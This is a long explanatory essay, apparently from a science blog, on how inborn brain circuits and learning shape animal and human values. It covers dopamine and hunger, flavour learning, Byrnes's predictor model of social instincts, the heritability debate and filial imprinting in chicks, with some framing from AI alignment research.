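AgRP neurons have no direct connection to the dopamine neurons. Bacharach and colleagues traced the effect through another part of the hypothalamus, the paraventricular nucleus. Activating AgRP neurons roughly halved the rate at which dopamine neurons received small inhibitory signals, from 1.32 to 0.62 per second, which may make the dopamine neurons more responsive. Stimulating the AgRP neurons' connections to the lateral hypothalamus, the route suggested by the homeostatic model, did not significantly increase the dopamine response to food.

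The extra dopamine affected how much the mice ate. When the researchers silenced dopamine neurons for the first five minutes after food appeared, the mice ate less over the next half hour. Silencing the neurons from the tenth to the fifteenth minute made no difference.

Bacharach and colleagues argue that hunger can be unpleasant in itself and also make eating more rewarding, which would make both earlier results correct. This is plausible, but they infer it from measurements of dopamine and eating, and the brain activity behind unpleasant feelings is still unclear. In another preprint, *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* (2025), Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues gave mice signals for food and for water in the same session. Many of the same dopamine neurons responded to both, but stimulating AgRP neurons increased only the responses to food signals,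 which supports the claim that the amplification is specific to food.

### How a mouse learns which flavour is nourishing

An animal tastes food before the calories reach its gut, so it has to connect the two to learn which flavours are nourishing. In *A lateralized pathway for associating nutrients with flavors*, Grove, Hakimi and colleagues (2025) gave mice two flavoured drinks. Licking one triggered an infusion of glucose into the stomach, and licking the other triggered an infusion of water. After six days, the mice's preference for the flavour paired with glucose rose from 35% to 81%. When the researchers silenced the mice's dopamine neurons during training, the preference went only from 48% to 53%, so those mice learned essentially nothing. They still ate normal amounts of food whose caloric value they already knew.

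Nutrients infused into the stomach caused a large release of dopamine in the front part of the basolateral amygdala, a region involved in attaching value to events. They caused little or no release in the striatum, where the standard account predicts the teaching signal. The release in the amygdala began about 48 seconds after the infusion started and continued for about nine minutes after it ended. It was stronger on the left side of the brain than on the right.

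To test whether this release was enough to cause the learning, the researchers gave mice flavoured drinks with no calories and triggered dopamine release in the same region 20 seconds after the mice drank one flavour. The mice came to prefer that flavour, but the stimulation did not make them eat more, and they would not work to get it. So a signal can teach an animal to like something without being rewarding in itself. A single number δ that raises or lowers the value of everything the animal does cannot describe this effect.

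Other findings suggest that the brain has several teaching signals rather than one. *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states* reports that some dopamine neurons track the body's hydration tens of minutes after a thirsty mouse drinks, while different ones respond to nutrients in the gut. Mice learned to prefer one fluid only because it rehydrated them better, but not if researchers silenced their dopamine neurons after the mice drank. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each connected to a different compartment of the mushroom body. In songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how well the bird has sung a note.

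Some neuroscientists doubt that the brain does reinforcement learning in the usual sense. Jeong and colleagues argued in 2022 that dopamine release in mice often fails to match prediction errors. They proposed that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning, and that the animal then looks back for whatever reliably came before them. If they are right, the equation for δ misdescribes what dopamine neurons compute, but the silencing experiments would still show that a mouse without the dopamine signal does not learn which flavour brings calories.

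### What rats learn readily and what they do not

Inborn circuits also influence which events an animal will connect with an outcome, as Garcia and Koelling demonstrated in 1966. Their rats drank distinctively flavored water from a tube, and each lick set off a flash of light and a click. X-rays or a toxic salt then made some of the rats ill, while others received an electric shock. Afterwards the researchers tested the taste separately from the light and noise.

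| What had followed drinking | Avoided the taste? | Avoided the light and noise? |
|---|---|---|
| Sickness | Yes | No |
| Electric shock | No | Yes |

Both groups had experienced the taste, the light and the noise together, so either could have linked its illness or shock to any of them. The sick rats linked their illness to the taste, while the shocked rats linked the shock to the light and noise. This bias makes sense for an animal that may eat something poisonous, since poison comes with a flavour much more often than with a light or a noise.

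These rats were old enough to have eaten many meals, so they might have already learned that tastes predict what happens in the gut. Gemberling and Domjan tested that possibility in 1982 with rats that were one day old. Sickness made them avoid a taste but not a texture, and shock made them avoid a texture but not a taste. Rats that young had had very little time to acquire the bias from experience.

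Newer work on feeding shows similar constraints. Grove and colleagues note that animals can learn to lick a flavoured liquid to receive nutrients in the stomach, but do not learn to press a lever for the same infusion. How long an outcome can be delayed also depends on what it is. An animal can link a flavour to illness that comes much later, but in pilot tests by Grove and colleagues, mice did not learn to prefer a flavour if the nutrients arrived separately from it. Silencing dopamine neurons prevented mice from learning about nutrients, but they could still learn that a flavour had been followed by sickness. The genome therefore seems to supply, along with a reward and a general learning rule, separate ways of learning particular kinds of things, each with its own limits on which cues count and how long the gap can be.

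In a 2013 study, Robinson and Berridge repeatedly showed rats a metal lever and then squirted a solution about as salty as the Dead Sea into their mouths. The rats learned to shrink from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to cause a sodium deficiency, which the rats had never experienced. The next time the lever appeared, the rats eagerly approached and gnawed it, even though they had not yet tasted the salt while deficient.

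Under the simple learning rule, however, the rats should have kept avoiding the lever until they tasted the salt again, found it good and received a positive prediction error, because every pairing of lever and salt had lowered V(lever). They changed at once, so they cannot have been relying only on a stored value for the lever. One explanation is that they had learned that the lever meant salt, and that an inborn circuit gave salt a new value once their bodies were short of sodium. Nothing in their lives had taught them that salt is worth seeking when sodium runs low.

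## How inborn circuits can respond to concepts learned later

When the rats were short of sodium, they ran to a lever, an object that no gene describes. Salt itself is an easier case, because the tongue has receptors for it. The nerves from those receptors reach the same parts of the brainstem in every rat, so a developing brain can connect them to a reward. Most people fear death and care what others think of them, but there is no receptor for death, a friend or a rival. People build up these ideas over years, and the genome cannot fix in advance which brain cells will represent them, just as it cannot for a hawk.

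### Why the genome cannot look up a concept

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the genome cannot attach a feeling to such an idea directly. He first considers developers who want an AI to value trees. The AI may well learn a concept of trees much like a person's, but before training nobody can tell which parts of the network will hold it, or in what form. So the developers cannot write a rule in advance that measures how many trees the AI believes there are.

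Turner thinks the genome faces the same obstacle. If he is right, genes can't specify a circuit that detects when a person is thinking about death and frightens them. Nor can they specify circuits that respond to thoughts about family, seeking power, cheating on a partner or somebody else's higher status. He makes an exception for the senses. The cells of the retina are in predictable places, so genes could wire a detector for cute faces to them and have it trigger a reward.

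Turner's argument leaves three possibilities. Evolution may have found a way to locate learned concepts, and engineers could copy it. Evolution may have found a way that engineers could not copy. Or the genome may be unable to locate most of the interesting contents of a human mind. Turner argues for the third. He thinks values develop as fairly simple inborn machinery, such as learning rules and reward signals, interacts with experience.

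Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, raised the same puzzle but held the opposite view. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he felt strongly that social desires, such as the wish to be in good standing, are inborn, but he knew of no good hypothesis about how evolution had made them so. The genome can include an instruction to connect dopamine neurons to a smell sensor. It is much harder to see how it could include an instruction to care about the result of a computation that involves a large part of the brain.

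Sutskever speculated that evolution might have specified a location in the cortex, like GPS coordinates, and made people care about activity there. This could work because neurons in the cortex mostly connect to their neighbours, so a job like processing speech ends up in one region, and the regions lie in roughly the same places in different people.

He then rejected the idea himself, citing children who had half the brain surgically removed and whose usual brain regions all ended up in the remaining half. Patel had just raised a related objection about people born blind. Other senses take over areas that normally serve their vision, yet he would be surprised if they didn't want to be liked. Turner had also argued from blindness. A circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would connect to something else in a blind person, yet blind people still care about others.

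These cases are strong evidence against a fixed location in the cortex, but weaker evidence against the possibility that evolution found some other method. Turner first put the chance that it had done so for thoughts about other people at under 4%. After a conversation with another researcher, he raised his estimate of the chance that the genome can access several such mental events to about 8%, and he later lowered it to 3%. He reached these numbers by judgement, not calculation. He made the last change partly because of a 1950s argument about pecking in chicks. The behaviour looks inborn, but research on embryos traced it to movements the chick makes inside the egg.

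### Training a predictor on a reflex

Steven Byrnes agrees with Turner that the cortex's concepts come without labels. His solution, in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a long essay from 2024, is to let the brain's own reflexes supply the labels. Adam Marblestone, who heads the research organisation Convergent Research, presented it as an answer to Sutskever's question in Patel's *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, while calling it very speculative. It works in three steps:

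1. An inborn detector responds to a crude cue. A circuit in the brainstem reacts to something small and dark scuttling across the field of view, and the person flinches.
2. A predictor learns to anticipate the reaction. The predictor is a small group of cells, perhaps in the amygdala, that receives signals from the cortex. When the person flinches, the inborn circuit sends the predictor a teaching signal, which strengthens its connections from the cortical cells that were active at the time or just before.
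3. The predictor triggers the reaction without the cue. Its output runs to a fixed place in the steering subsystem, so the person can react when the learned concept becomes active, even if nothing is scuttling.

In this scheme the genome specifies the detector and where the predictor's output goes. It does not need to specify where the concept of a spider will form, because learning finds the relevant cells wherever they are. So the cases that ruled out fixed coordinates do not rule out Byrnes's proposal. A blind child, for example, could train similar social predictors from inborn responses to voices and touch.

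Byrnes calls these circuits short-term predictors or "thought assessors", and he suggests that the brain has hundreds or thousands of them. One might predict a sweet taste and another crying. The learned value V, by contrast, is a single forecast. Byrnes's explanation of the salt experiment depends on this difference. He proposes that a separate predictor signalled that salt was coming, and that the steering subsystem gave this signal more weight than the rats' low V for the lever.

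In its simplest form, the predictor adds up the strengths of the connections from all the concepts that are active at that moment. It then corrects each of those connections:

change in connection = learning rate × (inborn signal − prediction)

Suppose a child has three relevant concepts, "spider", "cellar" and "bathroom". All the connections start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and the inborn alarm has a strength of 1.

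| Event | Inborn signal | Prediction | "Spider" connection afterwards | "Cellar" connection afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spider runs across the cellar floor | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The child looks round the cellar and sees no spider | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| A spider runs across the bathroom floor | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| The cellar is empty again | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Someone says, "There's a spider behind you" | none | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

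The first spider strengthens both connections equally because the predictor cannot yet distinguish which concept mattered. The cellar's connection then fades because the cellar often appears without an alarm, while the spider's connection keeps growing. The last event has no visual cue, but the words still trigger the alarm because the child's cortex has already linked the word "spider" to the sight of one, so hearing the word activates the same concept. This answers Patel's question to Marblestone about how anyone could fear a spider on their back without ever having been trained on that exact situation.

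If a child is daydreaming about a singer when the spider runs past, the simple rule would wrongly strengthen the connection from the singer. Byrnes proposes that the inborn circuit also turns the eyes and attention to the spider, which interrupts the daydream before the predictor updates. He also proposes that this predictor updates only while the person is attending to what the eyes are receiving. That is why the connection in the last row does not weaken, although no spider set off the detector.

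Less of the fear of spiders may be inborn than this example assumes. On another account, evolution gave people a tendency to pay attention to spider-like shapes, but they have to learn the fear from experience, such as seeing a parent recoil. Byrnes's mechanism could still operate in that case, but the teaching signal would come from whatever frightened the child rather than from the shape.

In *A Theory of Laughter* (2023), Byrnes similarly proposes that a group of cells in the hypothalamus or brainstem triggers laughter when there is some evidence of danger, there is stronger evidence of safety, and the situation is social. When a father tickles his daughter, her inborn circuits could treat the touch as evidence of danger, while a predictor that has learned that her father is safe supplies the evidence of safety. When adults joke, the evidence of danger could also come from learned concepts.

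Some clinical evidence supports the location. BrainFacts' *No Laughing (Gray) Matter* reports that people with gelastic epilepsy, which causes seizures of laughter, often have damage in the hypothalamus or at the frontal or temporal poles. A lecture text from Gresham College attributes the physical coordination of laughter to the brainstem. Neither source tests the three conditions, and because the damage occurs in several places, it does not point to the hypothalamus specifically.

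### How much of the inaccessibility argument survives

If Byrnes is right, the genome can produce a reaction to a learned concept without containing any description of that concept. This does not strictly contradict Turner, whose claim is about circuits that the genome specifies directly, and who accepts that the genome can influence learned concepts through the senses. But it makes his conclusion less dramatic, because the genome can set up a predictor that finds a concept such as "spider" even if it cannot locate the concept directly.

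One reader of Turner's essay argued that the problem was even easier for evolution to solve. Animals had circuits for regulating the body long before they had a cortex. The cortex then learned to predict signals from the body, so its concepts automatically became attached to those older circuits. Thinking about a dangerous-looking stranger with a weapon therefore triggers the older fear response. Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed these circuits, but he asked for evidence that they give the genome access to abstract ideas.

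Both proposals work best for concepts that regularly accompany an inborn reaction, as spiders often do. Turner challenged his critics to name a cue that accompanies being cheated reliably enough to explain why people care so much about punishing cheats, and he found the candidates implausible. Fear of death raises a similar problem, because no one can learn it by experiencing death. On Byrnes's account, it would presumably have to draw on predictors trained by other experiences, such as pain, suffocation and the loss of people one depends on. What each person has come to believe about dying would then partly shape the fear.

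### Wanting to be liked

Social desires are harder to explain than a fear of spiders because they involve another person's feelings, which no sense organ detects. Byrnes proposes that the brain uses its own feelings as training data. Suppose Anna has learned over the years what misery is like, and one of her predictors has learned to associate her cortex's representation of misery with real displeasure in her own body.

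Her friend Ben now walks in looking miserable. Inborn detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking set off a signal that Byrnes calls "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of the same species). Newborns' interest in faces suggests that people do start with such detectors. For a fraction of a second, the signal draws Anna's attention away from her own body. Her cortex's representations of feelings no longer have to match her own state, so they shift to match Ben's. The predictor responds to the representation of misery as it always has, but because the signal for another person is active, the steering subsystem can treat the displeasure as Ben's. The predictor does not update during that moment, so it does not learn that misery goes with a calm body.

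The steering subsystem then needs to turn Ben's feeling into a reward for Anna. Byrnes proposes two further quantities, which can be combined in a simple formula:

reward = a × f × p

Here p is how pleased or displeased the other person seems, from −1 to 1, f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and a is arousal, or how much seems to be at stake. If Ben is a friend (f = 0.8) and seems miserable (p = −1), Anna gets a negative reward, which Byrnes identifies with compassion. If Ben is an enemy (f = −0.8), the same misery gives her a positive reward, which is schadenfreude. A neighbour and a boss may both be friends, but Anna will usually react more strongly to the boss because a is higher.

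Byrnes argues that the same circuit produces a wish to be liked. Eye contact strongly triggers the circuit, and a person who looks Anna in the eye is usually thinking about her, so the circuit is most active when the other person's pleasure or displeasure concerns her. Over many such moments, the predictors learn to expect more reward from "Ben is pleased with me" than from "Ben is pleased". After that, just thinking that Ben is pleased or displeased with her can feel good or bad. Marblestone, for example, says he would be embarrassed if he imagined the AI researcher Yann LeCun listening and disliking how he had described LeCun's theory. Evolution could not have built in anything about LeCun or podcasts, but they can still trigger shame through a learned concept of an important person being displeased.

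If one circuit produces both drives, we might expect compassionate people to also care most about approval, but Byrnes thinks everyday experience contradicts this. He proposes that the circuit fires in different situations in different people. Someone who barely reacts to a voice across the room but reacts strongly to eye contact will mostly learn to want approval. He suggests that many autistic people may instead react readily to people in the distance but avoid eye contact because they find it overwhelming. This could explain why many of them care less about being admired but have fairly typical levels of compassion. The theory also implies that people with generally low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, should be driven more by status relative to compassion, but Byrnes says he has not checked this.

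He used to think that people want to be liked by those they like. He now thinks that whose approval matters depends on how high the stakes feel. His nine-year-old son worked hard to impress his parents but hardly cared about the admiration of a four-year-old who idolised him. The anecdote fits both views, as he partly concedes when he notes that liking someone and feeling that the stakes are high often go together.

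With a drive of this kind, the people around the learner determine what earns approval. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have acted as reinforcement and punishment since early in human history, and that norms spread partly in this way. The paper defines a norm minimally, as a regularity in behaviour. Children in two societies could therefore learn opposite manners through the same inborn circuit.

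A reader objected to Byrnes that approval alone doesn't obviously explain why people punish those who break norms. Punishing a liar wins approval only if onlookers already see punishment as a sign of valuing honesty, so something else must have started the practice. Byrnes replied that anger can first arise without a norm. If one sister wants pizza and the other wants sushi, they get angry because each stands in the way of the other's dinner. Everyone then notices that people get angry about things they oppose, so getting angry at a liar becomes a way to show an honest friend which side one is on. The reader found this plausible, though the explanation still lacks a rule for how someone moves from friend to enemy.

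### What experiments support and what is conjecture

Some parts of the theory have much more evidence than others. The inborn detectors are the best supported, since mice have an unlearned escape response and many species show inborn behaviour towards their own kind. The evidence for separate learned predictors is also fairly good. They fit the salt experiment and the flavour learning that Grove and colleagues traced to the amygdala, where the teaching signal was separate from reward. The 2026 preprint version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* also draws on research into visual detection in the superior colliculus, learning in the amygdala, and the brainstem's control of attention.

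The social circuit is conjecture. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes describes the cell groups behind it as hypothesised. In the 2024 essay, he considers his account of the detectors and predictors solid, feels fairly good about the parts on controlling attention and reading other people's feelings, and calls the particular social drives speculative and "oversimplified at best".

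He cites experiments in which rats chose a path that helped another rat, and in which rats freed a trapped companion only if they were friendly towards it. These results fit a friend-or-enemy setting, but he points out that a rat might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding, without reading the other rat's feelings. He also knew of no clear evidence that rats go out of their way to spite an enemy, though his circuit would allow it.

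Experiments could contradict the theory's claim that inborn social circuits can respond directly only to what another person seems to feel, not to what the person sees or thinks. If Anna works out that Ben is looking at a saxophone, her steering subsystem cannot use this information, because it has built-in signals for pain, arousal and pleasure but not for saxophones. To find the cells involved, Byrnes suggests that researchers locate the brainstem's face detector, trace where its connections go, and study each destination to see which one signals the presence of another person.

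### Heritable values

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected that human values are heritable. If genetic differences help explain why people value different things, he argued, the genome must influence values more than Turner allows. Turner replied that a value can be heritable without being hardcoded.

Heritability is a ratio:

h² = V_G / V_P

V_P is how much a trait varies among the people in a population, and V_G is how much of that variation goes with genetic differences between them. Heritability, the ratio V_G/V_P, describes differences between people and doesn't show how genes build the trait in anyone. Having two legs is about as inborn as a trait can be, but its heritability is low because nearly everyone has two and most exceptions come from accidents.

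The spider example shows how a learned trait can be heritable. Suppose one child inherits an alarm signal of strength 1 and another inherits one of strength 0.6. After many encounters, the connections from "spider" will settle near 1 and 0.6. Identical twins would tend to have a similar fear of spiders, so researchers would find the fear partly heritable, although no gene contains a description of a spider. Genes could affect the desire to be liked in the same way, for example by changing how strongly a person reacts to eye contact.

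Turner's reply therefore succeeds against the claim that heritability proves hardcoding. Miller's evidence still counts against any view that inborn differences hardly affect what people come to value. Turner's view does not need that assumption, since learning rates and the strengths of reward signals can also differ between people. Byrnes goes further and generally prefers to explain personality differences within a culture by the strengths of inborn drives. He reasons that if a habit were simply a good idea that anyone could learn, it would be odd for only some people to adopt it. He takes differences between cultures, by contrast, as a sign of learned norms.

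Heritability studies cannot show how much of a trait is learned if everyone in the study has learned it. In the 1960s, researchers tested people in 16 societies on the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which the fins on two equal lines make one look longer. American undergraduates needed one line to be about a fifth longer before the two looked equal. San foragers in the Kalahari saw almost no illusion, perhaps because they had not grown up among square-cornered buildings. A twin study of American students alone could have found high or low heritability without revealing that the illusion depends on where people grow up.

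More specific genetic evidence would bear more directly on Miller's case. For example, if particular genes changed how much people mind being cheated but not their general anger, fear or interest in others, that would be hard to explain with a few general settings.

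## Filial imprinting in birds

A chick's genes cannot specify what its own mother looks like, because hens differ and the same hen looks different from the front and from the side. Yet within a day or two of hatching, the chick recognises her and stays close. In this process, called filial imprinting, a young bird's social behaviour becomes limited to one object, or one class of objects, that it has seen early in life. Imprinting combines an inborn detector with learning, as does the fear of spiders in Byrnes's account, but in chicks researchers have separated the two by experiment.

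Douglas Spalding, a British biologist, described the behaviour in 1873, and the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz made it famous in 1935. Goslings from an incubator attached themselves to the first moving thing they saw within 36 hours of hatching. *Attraction to Motion* (2005) recounts that when this was Lorenz, or more exactly his boots, they followed him. Much of what Lorenz believed about imprinting turned out to be too strong. He thought that it needed no reward, could happen only in a short critical period, could never be undone, and determined whom the bird would later court.

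Chicks imprint without food or warmth, and the sight of a suitable object seems to act as a reward in itself. *Mechanisms of avian imprinting* (Bolhuis, 1991) describes an experiment in which chicks learned to step on one of two pedals to make a conspicuous moving object appear. They had never seen the object before, so the sight of it fits the definition of a primary reward. A chick snuggles up to the object and twitters softly when it is near, and gives shrill distress calls when it goes away.

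### A preference that survives brain damage

The evidence for an inborn preference came partly by accident. Gabriel Horn and his colleagues had found that a region in the roof of the chick's forebrain, the intermediate and medial mesopallium (IMM), stores what the bird learns during imprinting. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (McCabe, 2019) reports that damage to the IMM eliminated a chick's attachment to a coloured box or cylinder but only weakened its attachment to a stuffed jungle fowl, the presumed wild ancestor of the chicken, so something other than the stored memory was attracting the chicks to the fowl.

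Johnson, Bolhuis and Horn tested this in 1985. They hatched chicks in darkness and, at about 24 hours old, showed some of them a rotating red box and others a rotating stuffed fowl. A control group saw only white light. Either 2 hours or 24 hours later, the researchers gave the chicks a choice between box and fowl, and scored the percentage of each chick's approach activity that went towards the fowl. The results fit a simple sum:

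score(group, time) = C(time) + k(group)

C is the score of the control chicks, which had seen neither object, and k is the effect of training, positive for chicks trained on the fowl and negative for those trained on the box. Between the early and late tests, k was stable but C rose, so all three groups' preferences shifted towards the fowl over the day, including those of chicks that had seen only the box. Johnson, Bolhuis and Horn (1992), in *Predispositions and learning*, later confirmed this shift in box-trained chicks.

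Further experiments narrowed down what attracted the chicks. They preferred an intact fowl to a damaged one only if the damaged one had no recognisable fowl features left, and a head and neck alone attracted them as much as the whole bird. Later work found that the arrangement of the eyes and mouth was the important feature. Chicks did not prefer the fowl to a stuffed duck or a stuffed polecat, so the preference is not specific to chickens.

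In *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005) found a similar preference for movement. They filmed a walking hen, marked 13 points on its joints and showed only those points, as bright dots on a black screen. The 765 chicks hatched in darkness. Each spent half an hour on a treadmill, then six minutes in an 80 cm runway with a different display at each end. About 95 chicks took part in each comparison.

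| Choice of displays | What the chicks preferred |
|---|---|
| Walking hen or the same dots rotating rigidly | Walking hen |
| Walking hen or randomly moving dots | Walking hen |
| Walking hen or scrambled hen (same movements, dots displaced) | Neither |
| Scrambled hen or rigid or random motion | Scrambled hen |
| Walking cat or rigid or random motion | Walking cat |
| Walking hen or walking cat | Neither |

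The hen, the cat and the scrambled hen all show semi-rigid motion, in which some dots keep a fixed distance from each other while their distance from the rest changes. Vertebrates move like this because they have jointed limbs. Vallortigara and colleagues conclude that the preference directs the chick to the right class of objects, and that the chick then learns the details of one member of that class through imprinting.

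Chicks also approach things that start moving by themselves or change speed. *Assessing preferences for adult versus juvenile features in young animals* (Freeland, Emmerson and colleagues, 2024) found that chicks approach large and red objects. *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects* and *Naïve chicks do not prefer objects with stable body orientation* report null results for two other plausible cues, which is some reassurance that researchers are not simply finding whatever they look for.

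These preferences also vary with ancestry. *Newborn chicks show inherited variability in early social predispositions for hen-like stimuli* reports that chicks of three breeds all favoured a stuffed hen over a scrambled one in their first five minutes of vision, after which the breeds' preferences diverged. Other researchers selectively bred quail for several generations and changed which colours the untrained chicks approached. So selection can act quite directly on such inborn preferences.

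Experience still plays a part in inborn preferences. Chicks kept undisturbed in the dark did not show the preference for the fowl, but chicks that spent two hours in a running wheel at about a day old, still in darkness, did, even though the running gave them no information about what a hen looks like. Ducklings need more specific experience. They prefer the maternal call of their own species without ever having heard it, but the preference became less precise when researchers prevented embryos from hearing their own calls and those of their siblings before hatching.

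### What opens and closes the period for learning

Imprinting is easiest from about the first to the third day after hatching, partly because of the thyroid hormone T3. *Temporal hampering of thyroid hormone synthesis just before hatching* reports that T3 in the chick's brain begins to rise on the fifteenth day in the egg and peaks just before hatching. It rises again during imprinting, when T3 flows in from the blood, and chicks do not imprint if researchers block the inflow.

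Thyroid hormone can also reopen the sensitive period. Chicks that have not imprinted by four to six days old usually no longer can, but *Suppressive Modulation of the Chick Forebrain Network for Imprinting by Thyroid Hormone* reports that they can imprint about 30 minutes after an injection of T3, even into the IMM alone. *Thyroid Hormone Sensitizes the Imprinting-Associated Induction of Biological Motion Preference* (Miura, Aoki and colleagues, 2018) linked the same hormone to the preference for animal-like motion, which imprinting helps to bring out. The researchers trained chicks on a rotating red toy, then tested whether they favoured dots that moved like a walking chick.

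Imprinting also brings itself to an end, because a chick that knows one object well avoids strange ones and so has little chance to learn about them. Chicks can still learn after this avoidance begins, however. When researchers replaced a coloured ball that chicks had lived with for three days with one of another colour, the chicks avoided the new ball at first but preferred it after three more days. In later experiments the original preference sometimes came back, so the chicks had evidently kept the first memory while acquiring the second.

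The memory needs time to stabilize. In one experiment, chicks trained for two hours and then spent six hours in darkness. If the researchers gently turned the running wheel every half hour during that time, which prevented continuous sleep, the chicks showed no sign of imprinting the next day. The same disturbance did not impair imprinting if it began six hours later.

Chicks with damage to the IMM could still learn to tell two visual patterns apart in other training tasks. Imprinting therefore relies on memory storage that some other kinds of learning don't need. The sensitive period for imprinting also opens and closes at different times from others, such as those for birdsong.

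### How reliable the rule is

In a nest, the first large moving thing a chick sees is nearly always its mother, because she has been sitting on the eggs. McCabe suggests that even a detector so unselective that it accepts a polecat can be useful where a chick meets more adults of its own kind than predators. How well imprinting works therefore depends on the chick's surroundings as well as on the chick.

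A small calculation makes the dependence clear. Suppose that a chick meets conspicuous moving things one after another until it follows one. A share h of these encounters are with its mother, a share a with other animals and a share t with lifeless things such as blowing leaves. The chick follows any animal it meets, but follows a lifeless thing only with probability q. The chance that it ends up following its mother is then:

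P(mother) = h / (h + a + q × t)

With no inborn preference for animals, q is 1, and with a fairly strong preference it might be 0.2. The shares in the table are invented.

| Surroundings | h | a | t | P(mother) if q = 1 | P(mother) if q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nest with the hen present | 0.98 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 98% | 99.2% |
| Farmyard, hen often away, leaves blowing about | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 60% | 79% |
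| Farmyard, hen often away, many other animals | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 60% | 65% |
| Incubator with a human keeper | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0% | 0% |

In the nest, the inborn preference cuts errors from 2% to about 0.8%. It helps most when the main distractions are lifeless things, and much less when they are other animals, because the detector accepts those too. In the incubator it makes no difference. The chick's brain is the same in every row, so a test in the nest alone would make the rule look very good, even though it fails completely in the incubator.

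*Maternal and peer imprinting in mallard ducklings* found that ducklings reared together preferred stuffed ducklings to a stuffed mallard hen, even when the hen had been present and calling during rearing. This may matter little in the wild, since a duckling that keeps up with its siblings will usually stay near the mother they are following. But it suggests that following the mother is the usual result of the imprinting rule, not what the duckling has learned to do.

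### Boxes, boots and foster mothers

Imprinting misfired in Lorenz's goslings because the cue was present without the mother it normally signals. Laboratory chicks will attach to plastic cylinders and pictures on a computer screen, and *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting* notes that 15 minutes of exposure can be enough. Like small birds that keep feeding a cuckoo in their nest, the chicks respond normally to a situation that rarely arose by chance.

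The inborn preference gives some protection against such mistakes. Bolhuis and Trooster trained one group of chicks on the red box and another on the stuffed fowl, then switched them the next day. Chicks that started with the box shifted their preference towards the fowl, while those that started with the fowl hardly changed. A mistaken attachment to a box is therefore easier to reverse than a correct attachment to a hen. But the inborn preference protects only against objects without a head and neck. Chicks that lived with one live hen for three days and another for the next three came to prefer the second, because both hens had these features.

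Longer-lasting misfires occur when an animal's early companions shape its later choice of mate, a process called sexual imprinting. Kendrick, Hinton and colleagues (1998), in *Mothers determine sexual preferences*, showed this in mammals by swapping newborn sheep and goats. Goats raised 21 lambs and sheep raised 18 kids, according to Discover's *Maa-Maa's Boys*. As adults, the males preferred to socialise and mate with females of their foster mother's species. This preference remained after three years in flocks of only their own species.

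Females were more flexible. *Sex differences in the influence of mothers on the sociosexual preferences* (2001) reported that their mating preference returned to their own species within one to two years, although they kept some social interest in the foster species. Being raised by a foster mother changed only some of the animals' behaviour. The young played and groomed like their foster species, but their aggression, climbing, browsing and calls stayed typical of the species they were born into.

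In domestic chickens, sexual preference is separate from childhood attachment, although Lorenz assumed that the attachment fixed the preference. In one experiment, cockerels lived with an artificial object during days 1–15, 16–30 or 31–45 after hatching. At five months old, only the last group, which had never become attached to the object as chicks, showed a sexual preference for it.

Sexual preferences can also change if the bird has different experiences early enough. Male zebra finches raised with Bengalese finches usually courted Bengalese females as adults, but those that first spent three months with a female of their own species switched to zebra finches. Males that had already courted females in a series of tests before those three months still preferred the foster species, so early courtship seems to consolidate what the young bird has learned.

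Learning can look like an inborn preference. When a zebra finch and a Bengalese finch raised young zebra finch males together, the males grew up to court zebra finches, which looked like an innate bias for their own species. Carel ten Cate observed that the zebra finch parent spent much more time interacting with the young. When he reduced those interactions, for example by putting the zebra finch parent behind wire mesh, the males' preference shifted towards Bengalese finches.

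### Newborn babies and faces

In 1991 John Morton and Mark Johnson, one of the researchers behind the red-box experiments, applied the same scheme to human babies. They proposed an inborn system, Conspec, that directs a newborn's attention to anything laid out like a face, and a learning system, Conlern, that then learns the details of particular faces. They drew on experiments in which babies in their first hours followed a face-like pattern further with their eyes than a scrambled one.

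The newborn results are less secure than those from chicks. Several laboratories have reported a preference for face-like patterns, but in some attempts newborns followed a scrambled face just as far. In other studies, newborns preferred any pattern with more elements in its upper half, whether or not it looked like a face. That would make the cue cruder than Conspec implies, though it might still guide newborns to faces, since most top-heavy patterns close to them are probably faces.

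Unlike a chick hatched in darkness, a human baby tested within an hour of birth may already have seen a face. Monkeys are a partial substitute. *The Evolution of Social Orienting* cites a study in which Japanese macaques without prior experience of faces looked equally long at human and monkey faces and preferred both to objects. Like the chick's detector, theirs was not specific to their own species.

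In 2005, Vallortigara and colleagues could cite a preference for animal-like motion only in human babies aged four to six months, who might have learned it. In 2008, a team that included Regolin reported the same preference in two-day-old babies, using moving dots that represented a walking hen.

Johnson suggested that the newborn's preference for faces might depend on the superior colliculus, the brainstem's visual centre. Evidence from chicks does not support this so far. McCabe reports that chicks with and without the preference for the fowl showed no significant difference in a marker of nerve-cell activity in the tectum, the bird equivalent of the superior colliculus. A single marker could easily miss a small group of cells, so the brain region responsible is still uncertain.

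### Raising chicks and networks on the same images

An inborn preference for heads and moving limbs could lead a chick to its mother, but the chick must also recognise her from new angles. Justin Wood and his colleagues have asked how much inborn knowledge of objects this recognition requires.

Researchers hatch chicks in darkness and raise each one alone in a chamber where the only object in view is a virtual one. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) builds on an experiment in which each chick spent a week watching its object rotate through only 60 degrees, while cameras recorded the chick's behaviour day and night. When the researchers then showed the chicks new views of their objects, the chicks still recognised them.

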